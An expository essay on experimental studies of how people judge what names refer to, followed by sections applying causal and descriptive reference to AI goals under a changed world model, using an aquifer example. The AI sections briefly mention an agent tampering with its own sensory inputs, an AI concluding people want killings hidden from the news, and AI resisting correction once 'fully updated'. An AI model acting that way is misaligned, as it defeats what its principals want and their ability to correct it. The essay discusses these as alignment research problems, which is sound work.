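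Jackman therefore prefers the judgments of people who have tried to make their views consistent, as philosophers do. As a student, he favoured the descriptivist answer to cases like Gödel's, but he changed his mind after thinking about names whose descriptions fit nobody, because descriptivism implied that those names failed to refer. Jackman admits that Hong Kong students might resolve the conflict the other way and become descriptivists about both kinds of case, although he thinks this unlikely. His use of the Jonah results is also questionable because students may have chosen the real nobleman for reasons unrelated to names.

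If the disagreement survived reflection, Jackman would explain it with a principle of charity. Roughly, a name refers to whatever makes the most of the speaker's commitments true, with stronger commitments counting for more. Someone strongly committed to the idea that testimony is causally connected to its source would refer to Gödel, and someone less committed to it might refer to Schmidt. A single theory would then apply to both people, but it is hard to refute, like other theories with adjustable weights.

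| What makes a name refer | What a judgment about the name is | What real disagreement would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Facts independent of the speaker's psychology | A fallible opinion about those facts | Some people are mistaken |
| Speakers' dispositions to use and interpret the name | At best, a report of those dispositions | The name may refer differently for different speakers, or to nobody |
| The best way of making speakers' judgments consistent | Part of what determines the facts | If it survives reflection, the name refers differently for different speakers |

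### Whether experts judge alike

If judgments about names are fallible opinions, some people's opinions may be better than others'. Devitt thinks ordinary speakers are probably right about simple cases, but he prefers the judgments of philosophers and others who study meaning because he thinks their theories are better. Many linguists instead regard judgments about language as a direct product of the ability to speak it, which would give experts no advantage over other speakers.

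In *Expertise and Intuitions about Reference*, Machery (2012) tested whether experts in different fields agree. He recruited them by email and through mailing lists, and gave them the story of Tsu Ch'ung Chih with a question that clarified the narrator's point of view. Of the 409 participants, 272 were experts he could place in one field. He also tested 26 people with similar education but no such expertise.

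| Field | Participants | Causal-historical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | 35 | 89% |
| Phonology and phonetics | 32 | 88% |
| Computational linguistics | 28 | 86% |
| Philosophy of language | 31 | 84% |
| Psycholinguistics and neurolinguistics | 48 | 75% |
| Sociolinguistics | 31 | 71% |
| Syntax | 31 | 68% |
| Discourse analysis | 18 | 67% |
| Historical linguistics | 18 | 67% |
| Non-experts | 26 | 77% |

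Machery compared the philosophers and semanticists, who had probably read Kripke, with the sociolinguists, historical linguists and discourse analysts, who may pay more attention to the descriptions associated with words. In the first group, 86% gave the causal-historical answer, compared with 69% in the second, a significant difference. Machery argued that if expertise made judgments more reliable, it should move all experts in the same direction. Since it seemed to move them in opposite directions, he concluded that training biases their judgments.

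The full table gives little support to this explanation. Phonologists gave causal-historical answers as often as semanticists, though their work gives them no special reason to agree with Kripke. Syntacticians answered much like historical linguists. Across all nine fields, the differences are no larger than chance would often produce (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.19). Neither of Machery's combined groups differed significantly from the non-experts. To detect a gap like the one between 86% and 77% reliably, he would have needed about 250 people in each group.

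Overall, 78% of the experts gave the causal-historical answer, almost the same percentage as the non-experts. So the study doesn't show that expertise improves or biases these judgments. Most people in every field agreed with Kripke, but this can't establish that they were right.

Research on grammar supports the same conclusion. Culbertson and Gross asked people with different amounts of training to judge 73 sentences. They found that knowing about syntax didn't make participants agree more with one another, though some familiarity with experiments did. In a comment on Devitt, Machery (2012) noted that linguists' judgments often match lay people's, but acknowledged that the examples may be so simple that expertise makes no difference.

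In *Semantic Epistemology*, Devitt (2012) replied that Machery's doubts about philosophers' judgments lacked support. He also denied that judgments and usage are equally good evidence, arguing that only usage can show that the judgments are reliable. Devitt has the stronger case on this second point, since his later pilot study with Porot found that people's usage varied much less than their answers about reference.

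### Which conclusions depend on this dispute

The case against simple descriptivism does not depend on this dispute. People who can't describe Cicero still refer to him, whether because of a causal chain, their dispositions or the judgments they would reach on reflection. The dispute also doesn't affect findings about how people answer surveys, such as the influence of the speaker's point of view.

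The dispute matters more for the claim that "Gödel" could refer to different men in New Jersey and Hong Kong. If reference depends on speakers' dispositions, a real difference in how the two groups use names could make the claim true. If reference depends only on facts outside speakers, that difference would mean one group was using the name incorrectly. The dispute also affects arguments about whether beliefs or races exist, because the answer may depend on which theory of reference is true of the words "belief" and "race".

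The issue would be much less pressing for names if point of view explained most of the descriptivist answers, because Americans and Chinese could then have the same dispositions.

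## What an AI system could infer about carrying values into a new world model

People sometimes discover that something they care about isn't what they thought it was. The page *Ontological crisis* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out which goals to keep. An AI system could face a similar problem if its designers state its goal in terms of one world model and it later adopts a better one. It would then need a rule for carrying the goal into the new model, and the two accounts of reference suggest a causal rule and a descriptive one. The experiments on names show how often people's answers match each account, but they provide little evidence about which rule people would want an AI to follow.

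### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) described an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers know only classical physics, so they define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, which may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal no longer determines which states are good.

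Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because people want an agent to change the world, and an agent that values only its inputs may tamper with them.

His own method matches each state in the new model with an old state, or with a mixture of old states. If φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o, then the value of the new state is:

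U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over all the old states o

To find φ, de Blanc used a second map, from old states to new ones. If the maps are good, an agent can predict what an action will do in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, making the prediction there and translating the result back. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensory data. De Blanc measured the errors in all these predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one probability distribution departs from another) and searched for the maps with the smallest total error.

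He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
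| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent therefore walks to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been to stand on the second square, the formula would have made the middle square about half as good as the second, although nobody had decided that it should be.

The map depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels on the states or the history of how anyone first picked out the thing they valued. De Blanc's method is therefore a descriptive rule of the looser, best-fit kind, where the "description" is everything the old model predicts about a state.

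De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, a question the experiments on names only touch on.

### Diamonds and ghosts

In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) showed that even a simple goal can be hard to translate. He asked how to specify a program that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

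A longer example in Yudkowsky's *ontology identification*, on LessWrong, shows what can go wrong with a strict descriptive rule. He imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who build an AI that can consider only universes whose basic parts are atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, the commonsense response is to go on valuing carbon, now understood as atoms with six protons. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding, and his imagined AI cannot do it. The simplest explanation available to the AI is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. It would therefore try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer and ignore real diamonds.

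Yudkowsky mentions two better ways for an AI to find diamonds in a new model. It could look for things with the right structure, which roughly matches the descriptive account of reference, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which roughly matches the causal account. Either search may turn up several candidates. For instance, the lamp and the photographer also help to cause a photograph of a diamond, and some of the stones in the photographs may be glass.

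Rebinding can also settle a question of value that nobody has considered. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so an AI that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether to count carbon-14 as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some but not all of the parts of human minds.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) deals with an AI that serves someone else's values. People mostly value things they infer and can't directly observe. For example, they want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. An AI that learned from people's rankings of pictures of possible worlds might miss this. People would rank a world low if they saw mass graves in its news, so the AI could conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

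The AI therefore can't rely only on what people believe about the world, but it can't rely only on the facts either, because some things people value may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. With a descriptive rule, the AI would conclude that there is nothing to look after, which may be right. A causal rule might instead lead it to look after the draughts and curtains that started the ghost stories, which nobody wanted it to do.

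### Recent work on translating concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept in an old theory is sure to have a counterpart in a new one. Suppose that two groups of wells draw on the same aquifer. In simplified form, the aquifer's water level is a natural latent if:

- once the level is known, readings from one group of wells say nothing more about readings from the other
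- readings from either group alone are enough to work out the level

If the old theory predicted the readings correctly, any new theory that fully explains how the two sets of readings are related must contain enough information to recover the aquifer's level. So an AI could change its theory of groundwater and still identify what people meant by the level of the aquifer.

The guarantee covers only concepts that at least approximately meet both conditions. In *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post, a reader who had been studying the programme complained that it had big gaps and too few precisely worked examples. Researchers are still looking for precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out one approach, which pairs a world model with a utility function that scores possible histories of the world. The paper notes that the real world may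 not match the model.

### The aquifer called Lady's Spring

Suppose a town asks an AI system to protect the aquifer it calls Lady's Spring. People long ago gave that name to the water beneath a particular spring, and everyone believes this water supplies the town. The AI runs tests and finds that the town's water comes from another aquifer, under a nearby hill. The AI has the money to protect only one of them.

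This is a Gödel case with practical consequences. The AI protects the aquifer beneath the spring if it uses a causal rule, because the name originated there, but the aquifer beneath the hill if it uses a descriptive rule, because that one supplies the town.

Better translation between models would not be enough, because both water levels could be natural latents. The AI would then know exactly what each aquifer was but not which to protect. De Blanc's method would also have the problem of the middle square. The old model had one aquifer, which was either clean or polluted. The new model has two, and a state in which only one is polluted partly resembles both of the old states. The method would probably give that state an intermediate value based on how well each old state predicted the AI's measurements, not on what the town cares about.

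An AI that is unsure which rule the town wants could compare expected losses. Suppose that a wrong choice costs 100 units and a right one costs nothing. If p is the probability that the town wants the causal rule, then:

- expected loss from protecting the spring aquifer = (1 − p) × 100
- expected loss from protecting the hill aquifer = p × 100

| Probability that the town wants the causal rule | Loss from protecting the spring aquifer | Loss from protecting the hill aquifer |
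|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45 | 55 |
| 36% | 64 | 36 |

In the original Gödel design, the pooled share of causal-historical answers was 55% among Western participants and 36% among East Asian participants. If the AI could use these shares as probabilities, it should protect the spring aquifer in the Western population and the hill aquifer in the East Asian population.

The AI could also ask the town. A fully reliable answer would remove the whole expected loss, so asking is worthwhile if it causes a loss of less than 45 units in the first case or 36 in the second. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, an expected loss of 20 units remains, so asking is worth at most 25 units in the first case or 16 in the second.

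The result also depends heavily on assuming that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose losing the drinking water is a loss of 100 units and losing the spring is a loss of only 20. Even with a 55% chance that the town wants the causal rule, protecting the spring aquifer has an expected loss of 45, while protecting the hill aquifer has an expected loss of 11. The AI should choose the spring only if that chance is above 83%.

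### Referring to something and wanting it protected

The survey shares estimate how people answer a question about a name, but the AI needs to know what the town wants. A resident could agree with Kripke that "Lady's Spring" refers to the water beneath the spring and still, on hearing the facts, want the other one protected instead, because she cared about the spring as what she thought supplied her taps. Another resident might want the spring protected because her family has always held weddings there, whatever she thinks about names.

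A simple formula shows how little the survey figures might matter. Let s be the share of people who use the name causally. Let a be the probability that one of these people wants the spring aquifer protected, and b the same probability for someone who uses the name descriptively. Then:

probability that a resident wants the spring aquifer = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose nearly everyone cares mainly about drinking water, so that a is 10% and b is 5%. The probability is then about 8% if s is 55%, and about 7% if s is 36%. A difference of 19 percentage points in how people use names makes a difference of only about one point in what they want. In a town that held the spring sacred, a and b might both be close to 100%, and s would again hardly matter. The Gödel surveys provide estimates of s, but not of a or b.

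Even the estimates of s are doubtful. Many participants seem to have answered from John's point of view, and British participants often gave causal-historical answers about invented tools and games. A population average is also a weak guide to one principal. Most students in the 2004 survey answered two similar stories the same way, so a single answer from the principal could be more informative than that average.

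Reference may also change over time. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann used variants of Twin Earth in which speakers constantly apply a word such as "water" or "salt" to a different kind of thing. Participants tended to judge that the word's reference had switched. If the townspeople have spent a century saying "Lady's Spring" while pointing at their taps, a causal rule based only on the name's first use may not match how people use the name now.

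### Words for values

A causal rule of reference is harder to apply to words for a town's values than to words for its aquifers. Nobody introduced the word "welfare" by pointing at one object, so it isn't obvious where the rule should start. Value words may also have more than one set of criteria, as "scientist" and other dual character words do.

Philosophers have tested theories of moral words with a story known as Moral Twin Earth. In the version in *Shifty morals*, the people of Kantopia call actions permissible according to Kantian ethics, and the people of Utilitas do so according to utilitarianism. "Permissible" refers to different properties in the two places under both the descriptive rule, by which a word refers to whatever best fits its use, and the causal rule, by which it refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. Yet if people from the two places argued about whether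 a certain lie was permissible, they would seem to be disagreeing about one question, not just using the word differently. The two rules give different answers about the aquifer but the same answer here, and both may be wrong.

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether ordinary people use causal or descriptive reference for a moral word. In *Moral Valence and Semantic Intuitions* (2015), Beebe and Undercoffer varied the moral tone of the stories used to test reference, but did not test words such as "wrong".

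Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, came closest. Their participants read that a man named Dylan had tested a new knife by stabbing a passerby. One speaker says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and another, Jim, says that he did. The first speaker is Jim's classmate, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial. In the largest experiment, 521 people rated one of two statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

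| First speaker | "Jim and the speaker disagree" | "At least one of them must be incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Member of an Amazonian tribe | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |

In every version, people thought the speakers disagreed, but they became less sure that one of them had to be incorrect as the first speaker became more foreign. An earlier experiment with 248 people found a similar pattern. In a third experiment, with 299 people, an extraterrestrial said Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. The average rating for "at least one must be incorrect" was 5.2, compared with 3.7 for the extraterrestrial's claim about Dylan.

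These results don't show what "wrong" refers to. Participants may have thought each speaker was applying a different standard, or that moral claims are not the kind of thing that can be correct. The ratings for the extraterrestrial were also near the middle of the scale, so many people probably still thought someone had made a mistake.

Other surveys with moral words have mostly asked whether moral truths are objective. Most participants in Pölzler and Wright's *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019) denied that they are, but a person can deny this and still have firm views about what an AI should protect. According to the review *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, researchers have also tended to use general words such as "wrong" instead of richer ones such as "cruel" or "just". The richer words may be closer to how people would state their values to an AI.

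### Whether an AI's words inherit their reference

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that facts outside an AI system, including its causal history, help determine what its outputs are about. They imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a loan applicant a score of 550. Its programmers trained it to match the scores of human credit assessors, which is a reason to think the number is about her creditworthiness, even though nobody can find that meaning in any single part of the network. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, similarly argues that the names language models produce can inherit their reference from the human writing in their training data. If this is right, "Lady's Spring" in the AI's reports refers to the same aquifer as it does when the townspeople say it. That would help the town understand the reports, but it would not settle which aquifer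 to protect, because the town may have asked for the wrong one by name.

### One fixed rule

Designers could make the AI apply either the causal or the descriptive rule everywhere. They could test the rule in advance, and principals could learn to phrase their instructions to suit it. A fixed rule would also prevent the AI from choosing whichever interpretation was most convenient.

Each rule fails in some cases where the right answer seems obvious. A causal rule would lead an AI that values ghosts to look after curtains, and a strict descriptive rule would lead one that values diamonds to ignore real diamonds. A looser descriptive rule avoids the second mistake, but someone still has to decide which parts of the description matter most.

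*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more broadly that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the situations an AI's own operation creates. Once millions of people use AI to write, for example, honesty raises questions about authorship that nobody considered when training the system. This objection is strong against a fixed list of values but weaker against a fixed rule for reinterpreting them, since the rule can stay the same while its results change. But designers would have to foresee how the rule would behave in situations nobody has yet imagined, and neither of the simple rules looks good enough for that.

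### A rule for each kind of object

People care much more about having the original for some kinds of objects than for others. An AI could therefore use a causal rule for heirlooms and works of art, a functional description for tools and supplies, and chemical composition for medicines. This would fit the evidence about attachment better than a single rule would.

But the same thing often belongs to several kinds. The aquifer is a water supply and may also be a sacred place. People may apply two criteria even to a single natural kind, as Tobia and colleagues found with water, so a list of kinds would not always give the AI one rule. The new world model could also change which kind a thing seems to belong to. If the AI learned that the spring's water was unfit to drink, it might have to stop treating the aquifer as a water supply before it could decide how to protect it.

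Such a list could still provide reasonable defaults for routine decisions, but relying on it would be risky for decisions that could lead to something as harmful and hard to reverse as losing an aquifer.

### Asking

The AI can tell the town what it has found and ask which aquifer to protect. It doesn't have to ask what "Lady's Spring" refers to, so the gap between reference and endorsement largely disappears. When a search for diamonds turns up several candidates, Yudkowsky would also rather have the AI ask than act on a weighted mixture of the possibilities, especially if they call for different strategies.

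Asking only works if the AI is willing to accept the answer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to construct goals that lead an AI to accept updates from a principal. Roughly, a goal is corrigible if the AI would act the same way even if it were certain that no update sent through the proper channel would change its goal. Such an AI has nothing to gain by preventing an update.

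Uncertainty about what people want is, on its own, a less secure reason for an AI to accept correction. Once the AI thinks it has learned all it can from them, it no longer has that reason, even if its conclusions are wrong. Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The AI must also notice that there is something to ask about. According to the Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis*, changes in an AI's model could go undetected until something goes wrong. An AI might start using "Lady's Spring" for the hill aquifer in its plans, while its reports to the town looked the same. In Yudkowsky's more extreme case, the AI can no longer tell whom to ask, because its goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields.

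The wording of the question matters too, as it did in the Gödel surveys. "Do you still want us to protect Lady's Spring?" may get a different answer from "Do you want us to protect the water you drink?" A better question would describe both aquifers and what would happen to each under either plan. Principals can answer such a question about groundwater, but they may not be able to if the AI's new model is far beyond their understanding.

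Even so, this is the best of the five policies for the aquifer. The facts are easy to explain, the decision can probably wait a few weeks, and a town meeting is a small burden compared with losing a water supply.

### Acting acceptably under both rules

The AI could look for a plan that the town would accept whichever rule the town wanted. For example, the plan might stop farmers from spreading chemicals above either aquifer. Such a plan doesn't depend on p, which helps when nobody has a good estimate of p.

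Whether splitting the budget is worthwhile depends on how much harm partial protection prevents. If half the money prevents half of the harm to each aquifer, the loss is 50 units whichever aquifer the town wants. That is worse than protecting the spring aquifer alone when p is 55%, which has an expected loss of 45. But the first protective measures often prevent the most harm. If half the money prevents 70% of the harm, the loss from splitting is only 30 units, which is better than protecting either aquifer alone as long as p is between 30% and 70%.

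The AI can't always protect both aquifers, for example if a new railway tunnel must drain one of them. The policy also becomes harder to follow with more unclear words, since each new word with two interpretations doubles the number of combinations. An AI that insisted on a plan acceptable under all of them might do almost nothing. The policy makes more sense as a way to protect both aquifers while the town decides.

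### Inferring what people would endorse on reflection

An AI could instead try to work out what the townspeople would want if they knew the facts and had thought them over. This aims directly at what they would endorse, and it can handle cases that the simple rules can't. For example, someone who wanted ghosts to be happy might learn that ghosts don't exist and decide that what mattered was showing respect for the dead.

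In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about far more than they can ever show through their actions, so an AI must predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that human values have a structure that makes such predictions possible. For example, if the AI knows that a resident values her children's health and that she believes clean water protects it, the AI can infer that she values clean water without ever seeing her act on that value.

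But behaviour from before the discovery may not distinguish the two hypotheses. When residents gave money to protect Lady's Spring, they believed that the water beneath the spring was the same as the water in their taps. They would have given the money whichever they cared about, so the donations do not change p. The AI would have to look for cases in which only one of the two was affected, such as what people did when the taps ran dry but the spring kept flowing.

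People may also reach different conclusions on reflection depending on which examples they consider first, so an AI that chose the examples could steer them towards the answer it had predicted. Nobody could easily check a claim that the town "would" endorse a plan it had never seen. The AI should therefore treat such an inference as a guess to put to the town, and act on it without confirmation only when it can't ask and can't wait.

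### When principals disagree

Suppose that 55 of the town's 100 adults want the spring aquifer protected and 45 want the hill aquifer protected. If the AI protects the spring, it is certain to disappoint 45 people. If there were instead a 55% chance that the whole town wanted the spring protected, protecting it would probably satisfy everyone. Counting people also ignores how much each person would lose. If each of the 45 would lose three units without the hill aquifer and each of the 55 would lose one unit without the spring, then protecting the spring causes a total loss of 135 units and protecting the hill aquifer a loss of 55.

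The AI should first find out what the disagreement is about. Two residents who argue over which aquifer is "really" Lady's Spring may both want safe drinking water, and so have no practical disagreement. Others may not yet believe the AI's test results, in which case the town could ask an independent geologist to repeat the tests.

If people still want different things after that, more information may not help. Khoo and Knobe suggest that two people in a moral disagreement can make incompatible proposals without either saying something false. An AI that treated every such dispute as factual would keep looking for the mistaken side when the people needed to negotiate.

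A fixed rule would give the AI an answer, but only by ignoring one group. If the AI instead infers what people would endorse on reflection, it may find the same division. A plan that protects both aquifers is worth more in a divided town because it gives each side part of what it wants. If no such plan exists, the choice belongs to whatever body the residents already accept for such decisions, such as the town council. The AI can report the likely effects on each group, including any minority that stands to lose its drinking water, and avoid irreversible steps until that body decides.
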